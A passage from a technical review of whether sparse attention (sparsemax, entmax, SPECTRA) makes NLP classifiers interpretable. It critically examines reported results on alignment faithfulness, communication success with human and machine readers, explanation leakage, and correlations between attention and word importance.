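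The best and worst runs differed by about 0.01 for every method, including the stochastic matcher. Noisy training, one of the main arguments against stochastic methods, therefore made no visible difference here. A pass through the SNLI training data took 56 minutes with SPECTRA's budget and 28 with the stochastic matcher.

### Seeing the premise only through the alignment

In the whole-premise version, each premise word's own vector goes to the second encoder even if the word has no partner. The four listed pairs may therefore have little effect on the answer, and an F1 of 0.85 doesn't show that they were enough to determine it.

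The alignment-only version removes that route. It replaces each premise word's vector with the vectors of the hypothesis words aligned to it. The premise vectors reach the classifier only by being attached to the hypothesis words they align with. Guerreiro and Martins call this version faithful, and it has a stronger claim to faithfulness because the vector of a premise word with no active alignment can't reach the classifier.

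They conclude that the faithful models are generally competitive with the others. That holds for the first two sets of rules, but "exactly once" lets every premise word through, so it withholds very little. Only the budget produces a short list of alignments, and F1 fell by 0.03 on SNLI and 0.07 on MultiNLI when it was used. The stochastic matcher scored higher in this setting, but it also had to pair every word. A stochastic matcher with a budget would have been a fairer comparison.

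The comparison with optimal transport also depends on the version of SPECTRA. Guerreiro and Martins compare their whole-premise scores of 0.85 and 0.86 with 0.81 and 0.82 for the transport models of Swanson and colleagues, but the transport scores came from a test that masked every word without an active alignment. The closest match in SPECTRA is the alignment-only model with a budget of 4, which scored 0.82, compared with 0.81 for exact-4. The two systems use different encoders, so a difference of 0.01 means little.

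Even in the alignment-only version, some information about the rest of the premise reaches the classifier, because the first encoder produces contextual representations. The classifier also receives the whole hypothesis, and Guerreiro and Martins report no score for a hypothesis-only model, so it is unclear how much of the 0.82 comes from the four pairs.

Another of their experiments shows how little the aligned pairs can reveal about the answer. HANS is a set of sentence pairs designed to mislead models that rely on shortcuts such as shared words. For example, "The judge thanked the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer thanked the judge". An at-most-once model trained on MultiNLI correctly classified no more than 1.2% of the non-entailing sentence pairs in any of the three categories. When Guerreiro and Martins added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, accuracy rose to at least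 99.98%.

The two models gave opposite answers to almost all of these pairs, yet Guerreiro and Martins noticed similar alignments in both. They concluded that the extra training had changed how the later layers used the alignments. They judged the similarity by eye, but if they are right, someone who saw only the alignments could not have told which answer a model gave.

### Highlights in single texts

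Guerreiro and Martins also used a budget to select words from single texts, favoring adjacent words. On four classification tasks, F1 was within 0.02 of sparsemax and at most 0.03 below a model that read the full text. The selected words overlapped with human highlights more than sparsemax's did, with an F1 of 0.61 against 0.48 on beer reviews and 0.37 against 0.17 on hotel reviews, though the best stochastic method scored higher on the hotel reviews, at 0.52.

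The preference for adjacent words may matter more here than the budget, because people had marked whole sentences. In a similar model by Santos and colleagues, overlap on the beer reviews was 0.63 with that preference and 0.42 without it.

*Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* (2022) tested SPECTRA's highlights by inserting misleading sentences. On beer reviews, SPECTRA's score fell from 95.4 to 89.7, while a full-text model's fell from 93.8 to 59.5. On hotel reviews, SPECTRA did worse than the full-text model under this attack.

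### Choosing the budget

The user must choose the budget B before training, and the method gives no guidance on what it should be. Guerreiro and Martins chose 4 for SNLI to match exact-4 transport, and 6 for MultiNLI because its premises are about 50% longer. They based neither number on how many pairs the task requires or a reader can follow. In single training runs, raising the budget from 4 to 6 increased F1 on MultiNLI from 0.731 to 0.755 and made no real difference on SNLI. These scores appear to come from the whole-premise version, where the budget matters least.

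Later work hasn't settled the matter. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) also sets in advance what share of the text to select. *On the Trade-off Between Information Loss and Generalization in Sparse Attention* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that a constant budget becomes fragile on long texts, and recommends one that grows with the square root of the length. A text 100 times longer would then get ten times as many active alignments, which may preserve more of the information the model needs but gives the reader more to examine.

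A budget is more flexible than exact-k transport because the model may use fewer alignments than the limit. But it can't use more, and some inputs may need more. Suppose the premise is "A woman in a red hat sells apples at a market" and the hypothesis is "A person wearing something red is selling fruit outdoors". To confirm the entailment, a reader would have to check the person, the clothing, its colour, the selling, the fruit and the place, so a budget of four would leave out two of these.

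The whole-premise model could still use the missing words and answer correctly, so the list could be incomplete with no drop in accuracy. The alignment-only model would have to answer without them or recover their information from the vectors of neighbouring words. A list with fewer than four pairs shows that the limit made no difference, but a reader can't tell whether a list of exactly four is complete.

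## Whether a reader can predict the model's output from the selected words

Most of the experiments so far judged the selected words by counting them, comparing them with human highlights, or checking whether the network could still answer from them. Treviso and Martins tested whether a reader could use the words to guess which label a classifier had given a text. An explainer passes a few words from the text to the reader, which can be a person or a program, and the reader guesses the label from those words alone. Treviso and Martins argue that if the guesses are usually right, the words have communicated something about the classifier's decision.

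### The communication success rate

The communication success rate is the share of texts on which the reader's guess matches the classifier's answer. For example, if the two match on three of four film reviews, the rate is 75%.

| True label | Words passed on | Classifier's answer | Reader's guess | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | funniest, great | Positive | Positive | Yes |
| Negative | slow, bland | Negative | Negative | Yes |
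| Positive | strange, dated | Negative | Negative | Yes |
| Negative | excellent, wasted | Negative | Positive | No |

Three of the reader's four guesses match the classifier's output, so the success rate is 75%. The third review counts as a success even though the classifier and the reader are both wrong, because the reader's job is to predict what the classifier will output. The reader's guesses match the true labels only half the time.

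The explainer gives the reader the selected words without their order. The machine reader is a linear model, which learns a weight for each word and label and adds up the weights of the words it receives. Treviso and Martins kept it simple because a more powerful reader might do well even with bad explanations. They trained a separate reader for each way of choosing words. On SNLI, the explainer chooses words from the premise, and the reader also gets the whole hypothesis.

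### Selecting words during the decision or afterwards

The simplest way to get a short list of words from softmax attention is to take the k words with the largest weights. Treviso and Martins call this a filter, a term from older statistical work on variable selection. The classifier uses every word, and the k words are selected afterwards.

With sparsemax or entmax, the list can instead be all the active words, so no one has to choose k. Treviso and Martins call this selective attention and class it as an embedded method, because the model selects the words as part of making its decision. They claim that this makes the explanations more faithful, but the earlier doubt about contextual representations applies here too, and Meister and colleagues later found evidence against the claim.

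Sparse attention barely changed the classifiers' accuracy. The last column gives the results for a model of the same type as the reader, trained on the full text to predict the true labels.

| Task | Softmax (%) | 1.5-entmax (%) | Sparsemax (%) | Linear word model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (sentences from film reviews) | 86.16 | 86.11 | 86.27 | 82.54 |
| IMDB (whole film reviews) | 91.79 | 91.72 | 91.52 | 88.96 |
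| AgNews (world or business news) | 96.28 | 96.30 | 96.37 | 95.62 |
| Yelp (reviews in five classes) | 75.80 | 75.72 | 75.72 | 68.78 |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 78.34 | 79.20 | 78.78 | 69.81 |

### Success with a machine reader

Treviso and Martins then measured how often the machine reader's output matched the classifier's. For comparison, they also gave the reader random words and words chosen by gradients. In the results below, the first three columns are for the softmax classifier and the last two are for the sparsemax classifier.

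| Task | k | Random words (%) | Top k by gradient (%) | Top k by softmax (%) | Top k by sparsemax (%) | All active sparsemax words (%) | Average number active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 5 | 69.41 | 79.35 | 84.18 | 85.23 | 85.23 | 2.6 |
| IMDB | 10 | 67.30 | 86.30 | 93.06 | 93.34 | 93.24 | 12.9 |
| AgNews | 10 | 92.38 | 96.49 | 97.59 | 95.92 | 95.92 | 4.1 |
| Yelp | 10 | 58.27 | 70.54 | 81.00 | 82.50 | 83.55 | 23.9 |
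| SNLI | 4 | 75.83 | 76.74 | 78.66 | 82.89 | 82.04 | 8.3 |

For the softmax classifier, the words with the largest attention weights were more useful than those chosen by gradients, by 1 to 10 points on every task. They were also slightly more useful than the words chosen by repeatedly deleting the most attended word and rerunning the classifier.

Some of these success rates are high for reasons unrelated to how the words were selected. A reader given ten random words from a news article matched the classifier 92% of the time. On SNLI, a reader given the hypothesis and no premise words matched the classifier about 74% of the time, so the four premise words selected with softmax added less than five percentage points.

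### Comparing softmax with sparsemax

Treviso and Martins warn against using the table to judge whether sparsemax or softmax selects better words, because success rates are comparable only between explanations of the same classifier. Sparsemax has a higher success rate than softmax on SNLI (82.89 against 78.66) and a lower one on AgNews (95.92 against 97.59).

The reader's success rate depends on how predictable the classifier is as well as on the selected words. If a classifier labeled every review "positive", the reader would soon learn to guess "positive" every time and would be right 100% of the time, whatever words it received. A network trained with sparsemax is a different classifier from one trained with softmax, so the gain of 4.2 points on SNLI could mean that sparsemax picks more informative words, or that the sparsemax classifier is easier for a linear model to imitate.

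The reader's accuracy on the true labels is a partial check, since a predictable classifier doesn't automatically raise it. Switching from softmax to sparsemax words raised that accuracy from 71.00% to 74.76% on SNLI and lowered it from 95.61% to 94.48% on AgNews. The sparsemax words therefore seem to have been more useful for finding the right answer on SNLI, but this doesn't show that they better explain what the classifier did. It would have helped to report, for each classifier, how much the reader gained over a reader with no words.

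The two sparsemax columns can be compared fairly because they concern the same classifier. Passing on all the active words, meaning those with nonzero weight, seems to give the reader very little that a fixed k does not. Success was 1 point higher on Yelp, 0.9 points lower on SNLI and practically the same on IMDB. The results were identical on SST and AgNews, where sparsemax left fewer active words than k on average. With 1.5-entmax, which leaves more words active, passing them all on lowered success on four of the five tasks, including by 3 points on SNLI.

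The advantage of selective attention in these results is mostly convenience. It does about as well as a fixed k without anyone having to choose k, and it is easier to train than models that randomly sample which words to keep. One of those models had higher success rates on IMDB (94.72%) and Yelp (87.39%), but again with a different classifier.

### Why more words can make the guess worse

Treviso and Martins found that the reader's success at predicting the model's output first rose with the number of selected words and then fell.

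A reader given no words knows nothing about the text. If it receives every word, it has the same text as the classifier but can't tell which parts affected the decision, so it can only label the text in its own way. When the explainer passes on only some of the words, the selection also gives the reader information. Suppose a review contains both praise and complaints. If the explainer passes on both, the selection doesn't indicate the classifier's answer, but if it passes on only the complaints, the reader can infer that the classifier probably answered "negative".

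In one printed example, the 1.5-entmax classifier labelled a lukewarm review of the film *The Pallbearer* negative. A reader given the five most attended words, "slow", "brilliant", "nothing", "not" and "recommended", guessed correctly. A reader given the full list of active words, which also included "good", "enjoy", "highly" and "okay", guessed "positive".

The pattern was similar in translation from English to German, where the reader had to guess the next German word from the translation so far and a few English words. The reader's guess matched the model's word 22% of the time with no English words and 62.6% with the single most attended word under softmax. Adding more words made almost no difference, with 62.8% for three words and 62.6% for five. A single word chosen by gradients gave only 35%.

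### Human readers

For the human test, Treviso and Martins drew 200 texts at random from IMDB and 200 from SNLI. Two people for each set saw the selected words as a shuffled word cloud, with the full hypothesis for SNLI, and guessed the label without knowing which method had chosen the words. The acknowledgements suggest that they were colleagues. The next table gives their success rates beside those of the machine reader on the same texts.

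| Words shown | IMDB: number | IMDB: people (%) | IMDB: program (%) | SNLI: number | SNLI: people (%) | SNLI: program (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top k by gradient | 5 | 73.50 | 84.50 | 4 | 65.75 | 72.50 |
| Top k by softmax | 5 | 89.25 | 93.00 | 4 | 72.00 | 76.50 |
| Top k by sparsemax | 5 | 89.00 | 89.50 | 4 | 68.25 | 88.00 |
| All active sparsemax words | 12.8 | 87.75 | 92.50 | 8.0 | 72.25 | 82.00 |
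| All active 1.5-entmax words | 27.2 | 86.50 | 92.50 | 12.9 | 75.25 | 77.00 |

Selective sparsemax gave people almost no benefit over the top softmax words. On IMDB they did 1.5 points worse with about 13 sparsemax words than with five softmax words, a difference of six guesses in 400. On SNLI they did 0.25 points better with eight sparsemax words than with four softmax words, a difference of one guess in 400. The comparison is again between two classifiers, but the results give no sign that better controls would have revealed an advantage. For the same softmax classifier on IMDB, people did almost 16 points better with words chosen by attention weights than with words chosen by gradients.

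The best human result on SNLI in this table came from 1.5-entmax, which selected an average of 12.9 words. SNLI premises average 14 words, so people were reading nearly the whole premise.

Readers could also tick a box to say they were unsure. On IMDB, they ticked it for 10% of the sparsemax lists and 23% of the softmax lists. On SNLI, they ticked it more often for sparsemax (35%) than for softmax (25%).

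When the sparsemax list for SNLI grew from four words to eight, people's success rose by 4 points but the program's fell by 6. A program may therefore be a poor guide to how many words a person needs.

The human test may also have been a poor measure of how well readers understood the classifier. The softmax classifier was right on about 92% of IMDB reviews, so someone who knew nothing about it but always recognised whether a review was favourable would match it about 92% of the time. That is more often than the readers did with any of the lists above. On SNLI, people who saw the four softmax words gave the true label 82.75% of the time and the classifier's answer only 72.00% of the time. Treviso and Martins seem to have left out pairs whose true label was neutral, but the classifier could still answer "neutral" on the rest, which may account for some of this gap. Even so, the readers seem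 to have worked out the answer for themselves. No group guessed without any selected words, so the study cannot show how much the words helped.

### Training the explainer and the reader together

Treviso and Martins also trained a separate network, the explainer, to select words that would help the machine reader predict the output of a finished softmax classifier. They trained the explainer and the reader together. The explainer selects words with sparsemax during training and passes on the top few in testing. They also trained it to reproduce the classifier's internal vectors, so that it would take some account of how the classifier reached its answer.

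The two programs could end up using a code. The explainer could pass on a full stop for "positive" and a comma for "negative", and the reader would always predict correctly without receiving any of the review's content. To reduce this risk, Treviso and Martins banned 127 very common words, such as articles and prepositions, and hid the classifier's answer from the explainer most of the time. By the end of training, the explainer received the answer with a probability of 20%.

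| Task | Average number of words | People (%) | Program (%) | Lists on which people were unsure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 2.7 | 96.75 | 98.50 | 12 |
| SNLI | 2.8 | 58.00 | 93.50 | 65 |

On IMDB this was the best result in the study, 7.5 points above the same classifier's top softmax words, with about half as many words. On SNLI, people did worse with this method than with any other, while the program did best with it. The program had evidently learned to use something in the lists that people couldn't.

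In one printed example, the premise describes a woman riding a horse inside a fence with a cow, and the hypothesis is "The woman is riding a horse." The explainer passed the words "cow", "horse", "fence" and "inside" to the program. The program correctly predicted the classifier's output, "entailment", although the list included neither "woman" nor "riding".

Treviso and Martins looked for codes by measuring the entropy of the selected words, which is low when an explainer keeps using the same few words. They also varied how often the explainer received the classifier's answer. These are the results on validation data.

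| How often the explainer receives the answer | IMDB success (%) | IMDB entropy | SNLI success (%) | SNLI entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 93.04 | 6.16 | 80.74 | 9.81 |
| 20% | 98.52 | 6.05 | 93.44 | 9.81 |
| 50% | 99.68 | 5.63 | 95.81 | 9.45 |
| Always | 99.92 | 3.72 | 97.49 | 9.01 |

The other methods, except random selection, had entropies of 9.4 to 11.4 on IMDB and 8.3 to 9.9 on SNLI. The test therefore indicated a problem on IMDB, where people could read the lists very well, but no problem on SNLI, where people could not read them well. A better warning sign on SNLI is that success rose by almost 13 points when the explainer began to receive the answer one time in five, while the reader's accuracy on the true labels rose by only 5 points.

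### Codes that look like explanations

The high score on IMDB does not prove that the explanations are good either. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a system in which a hidden classifier first reads the whole review. A selector then passes on the first word if the hidden classifier's answer is positive and the first two if it is negative, and a second classifier decodes the answer. In a disguised version, the selector instead passes on the three most positive or most negative words, depending on the hidden classifier's answer. A person would find such a list convincing and guess the answer correctly, but the list would not show how the hidden classifier reached it. An explainer that has learned to pass on "great" and "excellent" for every positive answer would have the same fault.

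*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) shows that when a selector and a predictor are trained together, the selector can encode the prediction in its choice of inputs, even if no one designed such a code. *Hide&Seek* (2026) shows that two methods that train them together, L2X and INVASE, can still leak information when the output depends only on the range that an input's value falls in.

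In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) looked for such leaks in models that highlight words and then predict from them. They tested whether a new classifier could predict the label from only the positions of the highlighted words. On IMDB, where guessing would give 50% accuracy, the classifier reached 69% for one jointly trained model and 54% for a model whose two parts train separately. This shows that the positions carried information about the label, but not that the original model used it.

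Selective attention is less prone to this problem than the joint explainer, because its classifier trains only on the task and is not rewarded for helping a reader. But the reader trains on thousands of lists and can learn any regularity in them. If a network happened to attend to the full stop mostly when it answered "contradiction", the reader would learn to use the full stop, and the success rate would rise.

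### Withholding the words during the test

Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, argue that the precautions taken by Treviso and Martins probably solve only part of the problem. They propose showing explanations to the reader, which they call a student, only during training. The student then has to predict the classifier's answers on new texts without explanations. Explanations that merely encode individual answers don't help in this test, because the student can't see them when making predictions.

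Pruthi and colleagues tried this on IMDB with seven ways of choosing the most important 10% of words, including ordinary dense attention. They also included a deliberate code that marked the first tenth of the review if the answer was positive and the second tenth if it was negative. A student model trained on 1,000 reviews matched the classifier 91.5% of the time without explanations, 93.9% with attention and 82.8% with the code. They say the code would score perfectly in the earlier test. That isn't quite right if the reader receives the words without their positions, but a code based on the choice of words would avoid this problem.

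Pruthi and colleagues found that attention explanations helped people predict a classifier's answers no better than random words did. They had 30 crowdworkers study 40 reviews with explanations and then predict its answers on 20 without. The classifier had misclassified half of the reviews, so recognising the true sentiment was not enough. The average success rate was 69% after attention explanations and 75% after random words, a difference that was not statistically significant.

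Treviso and Martins returned to this approach with three colleagues in *Learning to Scaffold* (Fernandes et al., 2022). They acknowledge that training directly for communication success sometimes produced codes made of punctuation or common words. Their new explainer learns how much weight to give each attention head in a transformer, with the goal of improving a student model that gets no explanations after training. After learning from 500 IMDB reviews, a student matched the classifier 81.7% of the time if it had seen no explanations, 83.0% if the explanations averaged all 48 heads, and 91.5% if they used the learned weights.

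In this explainer, sparsemax selects attention heads rather than words, and ordinary softmax spreads the final weights over the words. In a task where the model rates the quality of translations, the correlation between the student's ratings and the model's was 0.86 when sparsemax selected the heads, 0.74 when softmax weighted them all, and 0.77 without explanations. Fernandes and colleagues also found that the explanations agreed better with human highlights of film reviews than the average of all heads did. They did not test whether the explanations helped people predict the model's output.

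Researchers still test explanations both by showing them during the test and by having the predictor learn from them beforehand. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* trains one program with explanations and another without them to predict a model's answers, but it also supplies explanations for the test examples. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compared the two approaches on question answering. For template-generated descriptions of important words, the gains from seeing an explanation during the test correlated weakly or even negatively with the gains from learning from it beforehand.

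Large language models have begun to replace people as readers, and they can also work out the answer for themselves. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) used a balanced test in which the classifier was wrong on half of the texts. A language model that always gave the true label would therefore have matched the classifier's output 50% of the time. Given only the task description and the class names, the language models matched it more than 70% of the time on several datasets, so they shared many of the classifier's mistakes even without an explanation. Adding explanations changed their predictions only slightly.

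Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class 1" prevented this shortcut, but the best-scoring explanation was then one that just revealed which class each label stood for. Poché and colleagues recommend including a deliberate leak of this kind as a baseline and testing on more of the classifier's mistakes. Treviso and Martins drew their IMDB reviews at random, so the softmax classifier probably misclassified only about 16 of the 200.

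## Whether active alignments point to the inputs that matter

A reader can guess a model's answer from words that had little effect on it. To find out whether the attended words did affect the answer, researchers compare attention weights with separate estimates of each word's influence. They first did this for dense attention in 2019, and Meister and colleagues extended the tests to sparse attention in 2021. Meister and colleagues concluded that their results did not support the claim that sparsity makes models more interpretable. Some of their results are more favorable to sparse attention than that conclusion suggests, but the results do show that a few active positions do not necessarily correspond to a few influential words.

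### The 2019 dispute

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that attention is a faithful explanation only if the words with the largest weights affect the output most and moving the weight to other words changes the prediction. They tested both conditions on text classification, question answering and SNLI. Most of their models encoded the text with a BiLSTM, a pair of recurrent networks that process it in opposite directions, so the vector at each word can hold information from anywhere in the text.

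They tested the condition about influence with Kendall's rank correlation. For every pair of words in a text, it checks whether the word with more attention also has the higher importance score. The correlation is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation. The importance scores below come from gradients. The last column shows results for a simpler encoder that processes each word separately, and the ranges cover the different labels in each dataset.

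| Dataset | BiLSTM | Encoder that keeps words separate |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 |
| SST | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 |
| 20News (posts about hockey or baseball) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 |
| SNLI | 0.36–0.42 | 0.53–0.59 |

A correlation of 0.37 means that about 68% of word pairs are ranked in the same order by attention as by importance, compared with 50% by chance. Jain and Wallace suspected that the correlation was weak because the BiLSTM mixes information across words. It computes attention over vectors that every word may have influenced, but people read each weight as if it belonged to a single word.

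"Attention is not Explanation" also searched for very different attention weights that left a model's prediction almost unchanged, and often found them. In one negative film review, the model's attention was highest on "waste", but weights that were highest on "was" gave practically the same output. The paper suggested that sparse attention might do better, because when a model explicitly selects a few inputs, those inputs are responsible for the output by construction.

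In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested classifiers of reviews and questions by setting attention weights to zero one after another, largest first, and rescaling the rest each time, until the classifier changed its answer. If attention ranked the inputs by importance, this should have required zeroing only a few weights. But in every model whose encoder combined information from different words, zeroing weights in an order based on gradients was faster than following the attention order on at least 1.6 times as many texts as it was slower. In models without an encoder, the answer changed after far fewer weights were zeroed, and attention generally ranked the inputs at least as well as gradients did.

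Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). They found the low correlations convincing but objected to the search for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had changed the weights separately for each text while keeping the rest of the model fixed, so they had not shown that any trained model would produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained complete models to copy the original predictions with different attention weights. This worked on some datasets, but the weights differed less from the originals than those found in the earlier search.

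They also gave the BiLSTM's attention weights to a simple network that processes each word separately. On IMDB, this network reached an F1 of 0.905 with the BiLSTM's weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself, 0.863 with equal weights, and 0.700 with weights from a model trained to attend elsewhere. The BiLSTM's weights therefore marked informative words well, even though they correlated only weakly with the BiLSTM's own sensitivity to those words.

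Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the answer depends on whether one wants a plausible or a faithful explanation. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why anyone who wants faithful importance scores would take them from attention when other methods exist for that purpose. This is a fair question about dense attention. For sparse attention, one possible reason is that a zero weight removes the corresponding term from the computation.

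### One active position, several influential words

A zero attention weight removes a vector, though, and that vector may hold information from many words. Suppose a model classifies the review "The film was not good" and puts all its attention on the vector at "good". Suppose half of the influence on that vector comes from "good", 40% from "not" and 10% from "film". The model has one active alignment, but three words affect its answer. A person who saw only "good" would miss "not", which reverses the meaning.

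Meister and colleagues measured this spread with normalised entropy. If p₁ to pₙ are the shares of influence that n words have on one vector, then:

normalised entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + pₙ log pₙ) / log n

It is 0 if one word has all the influence and 1 if every word has equal influence. The calculation for the five-word review is below.

| Shares of influence | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
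| 0.5, 0.4, 0.1, 0, 0 | 0.59 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 1 |

In the example, the attention weights have an entropy of 0, but the influence of the words has an entropy of 0.59. Meister and colleagues wanted to know whether making attention sparser would also make the influence of the words sparser.

### Models, data and sparsegen

The study used three of the datasets from the 2019 dispute: IMDB, SST and 20News. The encoder was either a BiLSTM or a small transformer with two layers and one attention head. A final attention step combined the encoder's vectors into a weighted sum, and the classifier predicted the label from that sum. The baseline models correctly classified about 90% of IMDB reviews, 91% of 20News posts, and 79% (transformer) or 82% (BiLSTM) of SST sentences. The study doesn't give the accuracy of the sparsemax or sparsegen models, so it doesn't show how sparsity affected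 accuracy.

20News and SST are questionable datasets for this purpose. Wiegreffe and Pinter had found that forcing a BiLSTM to give every word equal attention lowered its F1 from 0.942 to 0.934 on 20News, from 0.831 to 0.822 on SST, and from 0.902 to 0.879 on IMDB. They dropped 20News on the grounds that attention can't explain a model that doesn't need it, and kept SST as a borderline case. The IMDB results therefore probably deserve the most weight.

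Meister and colleagues compared softmax with sparsemax, and also varied the sparsity gradually with sparsegen, the function that Laha and colleagues had built by adding a parameter λ to sparsemax:

weights = the p in the simplex that makes ‖p − z‖² − λ‖p‖² smallest

Again, z is the scores. The added term rewards a large sum of squared weights, which is highest when one word has all the weight. If λ is 0, the formula is sparsemax. Raising λ towards 1 pushes the weight onto fewer words, and making it strongly negative spreads the weight more evenly. These are the weights for the earlier scores, 1.0, 0.8 and 0.1.

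| λ | Weights | Active words |
|---|---|---|
| −9 | 0.37, 0.35, 0.28 | 3 |
| 0 | 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.7, 0.3, 0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |

### How far the encoders mixed the words

Meister and colleagues measured each word's influence on a vector by how much the vector's length changes when the word changes very slightly. They then computed the normalised entropy of the resulting shares of influence and averaged it.

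| Encoder and attention | IMDB | 20News | SST |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, softmax | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| BiLSTM, sparsemax | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Transformer, softmax | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| Transformer, sparsemax | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.63 |

These normalised entropies are high. The average review in this version of IMDB has 179 words, and at that length 40 equally influential words would give a normalised entropy of 0.71. A single active alignment in the BiLSTM could therefore bring in information from dozens of words, whether the attention uses sparsemax or softmax.

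The entropy figures reported by Meister and colleagues don't support their further suggestion that sparse attention may encourage the encoder to mix words more. With sparsemax, entropy was lower in five of the six comparisons and 0.01 higher in the other, the BiLSTM on IMDB. Most of the differences are small compared with the standard deviations of 0.05 to 0.12, so the safest reading is that sparsemax left the amount of mixing about the same.

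They had another reason to think that encoders can move information around. Like Wiegreffe and Pinter, they trained models to attend to different places from an original model. When they started from the original model's parameters and kept them frozen, the BiLSTM's accuracy on IMDB fell from 90% to 76%. When they trained a whole new network this way, accuracy stayed at 90%. The new network had presumably learned to put the information it needed into the vectors it was allowed to attend to. If so, the position of an active alignment is weak evidence of where in the text the information came from.

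### Attention and the importance of words

Meister and colleagues then repeated the correlation test from 2019, using gradients and also the change in the prediction after deleting each word.

| Dataset | Encoder | Gradients, softmax | Gradients, sparsemax | Deletion, softmax | Deletion, sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | BiLSTM | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| IMDB | Transformer | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
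| SST | BiLSTM | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| SST | Transformer | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 20News | BiLSTM | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| 20News | Transformer | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.14 |

They emphasise that the correlation falls as attention gets sparser, citing IMDB, where raising λ in sparsegen lowered it. The largest change in the table, a drop from 0.67 to 0.44 for the IMDB transformer, fits that account, but the next largest is a rise from 0.25 to 0.45 for the SST BiLSTM. Sparsemax lowered the correlation in seven of the twelve comparisons and raised it in five.

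The two importance measures also give different results. For the softmax transformer on IMDB, attention has a correlation of 0.67 with gradients and 0.20 with deletion. Using deletion alone, sparsemax would appear to make no difference to that model.

The correlation may also be biased against sparse attention. Meister and colleagues used tau-b, a version of Kendall's measure that partly corrects for ties. Sparse attention creates many ties because every inactive word has a weight of exactly zero, while the words' importance scores nearly always differ. Suppose 20 of the 179 words in a review are active. Even if those were the 20 most important words, in exactly the right order, tau-b would be only 0.46, a limit that doesn't apply to softmax attention. A fall from 0.67 to 0.44 could therefore happen without attention becoming any worse at finding the important words. The study doesn't report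 how many words were active, so we can't tell how much of the fall comes from ties.

Jain and Wallace acknowledged a related problem with their own test. Kendall's tau gives equal weight to the order of important and unimportant words, so attention could agree well with importance on the top few words and still score low. Comparing only the active words with the same number of most important words would have suited sparse attention better.

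### Why attention matches the vectors so well

Sparsemax attention correlated almost perfectly with the importance of the encoder's vectors, as opposed to the words. When importance was measured with gradients, the correlation in the BiLSTM models rose from between 0.77 and 0.80 under softmax to 0.97 or 0.98 under sparsemax. Meister and colleagues therefore accept that sparse attention may identify the influential vectors.

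Much of this agreement is built into the calculation. The classifier receives the sum of each vector times its weight, so a small change in one vector can affect the output in two ways:

effect of changing vector i = weight i × (the output's response to the weighted sum) + (the effect of the changes it causes in the attention weights)

The output responds to the weighted sum in the same way whichever vector changes. If the attention weights stayed fixed, ranking the vectors by gradient would therefore give the same order as ranking them by attention weight, under both softmax and sparsemax. Under softmax, the two rankings differ because the attention weights change when the vectors do.

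Under sparsemax, a vector with a weight of zero gets a gradient of exactly zero, so all inactive vectors tie for last place on both lists. Every active vector with a non-zero gradient ranks above them on both. In the example with 20 active words out of 179, this alone would produce a correlation of about 0.94, even if the two lists ranked the 20 active vectors in unrelated orders. Deleting a vector with a weight of zero leaves the output unchanged, and the BiLSTM's correlations with deletion were also 0.98 or 0.99.

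The 0.98 figure still holds for the model. It confirms that the active alignments show which vectors entered the weighted sum, as they would in any working implementation of sparsemax. It isn't evidence that training taught the model to attend to the right inputs.

The transformer result is harder to explain. The correlation between a vector's sparsemax attention weight and the effect of deleting that vector was only 0.15 to 0.25. If the vectors could affect the output only through the weighted sum, deleting one with zero weight should have had no effect. Either the vectors reached the classifier by another route or the deletion worked differently in the transformer, and Meister and colleagues do not discuss which.

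### Does importance spread out or concentrate?

Meister and colleagues also asked whether sparser attention leaves fewer influential words in the text as a whole. They computed the normalised entropy of the words' importance for the final prediction and measured its correlation with λ.

| Encoder | IMDB | 20News | SST |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | −0.935 | −0.675 | −0.866 |
| Transformer | −0.830 | −0.409 | −0.810 |

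All six correlations between λ and the entropy of importance are negative. The paper states that this implies the entropy "increases as we raise the degree of sparsity". But it defines a larger λ as sparser, so a negative correlation means that the entropy decreases. As printed, the table shows that importance was concentrated on fewer words as attention became sparser, which is the opposite of the paper's interpretation. The version published at the 2021 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics contains both the table and the sentence that contradicts it.

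The direction of λ isn't really in doubt, because Laha and colleagues' formula and one of their passages both make the weights sparser as λ approaches 1. An earlier sentence of theirs reverses the two limits, which may have caused some confusion. The signs in the table could still be wrong and the sentence right, but the paper doesn't include enough information to tell.

Even if the table is right, it gives sparse attention only modest support. A rank correlation of −0.935 shows that entropy fell very consistently as λ rose, but it doesn't measure how far entropy fell. Meister and colleagues report that entropy stayed quite high in all their models and settings. The mistake therefore doesn't change their main finding that even the sparsest attention didn't reduce the influence to a small set of words.

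### A task in which the right answer is known

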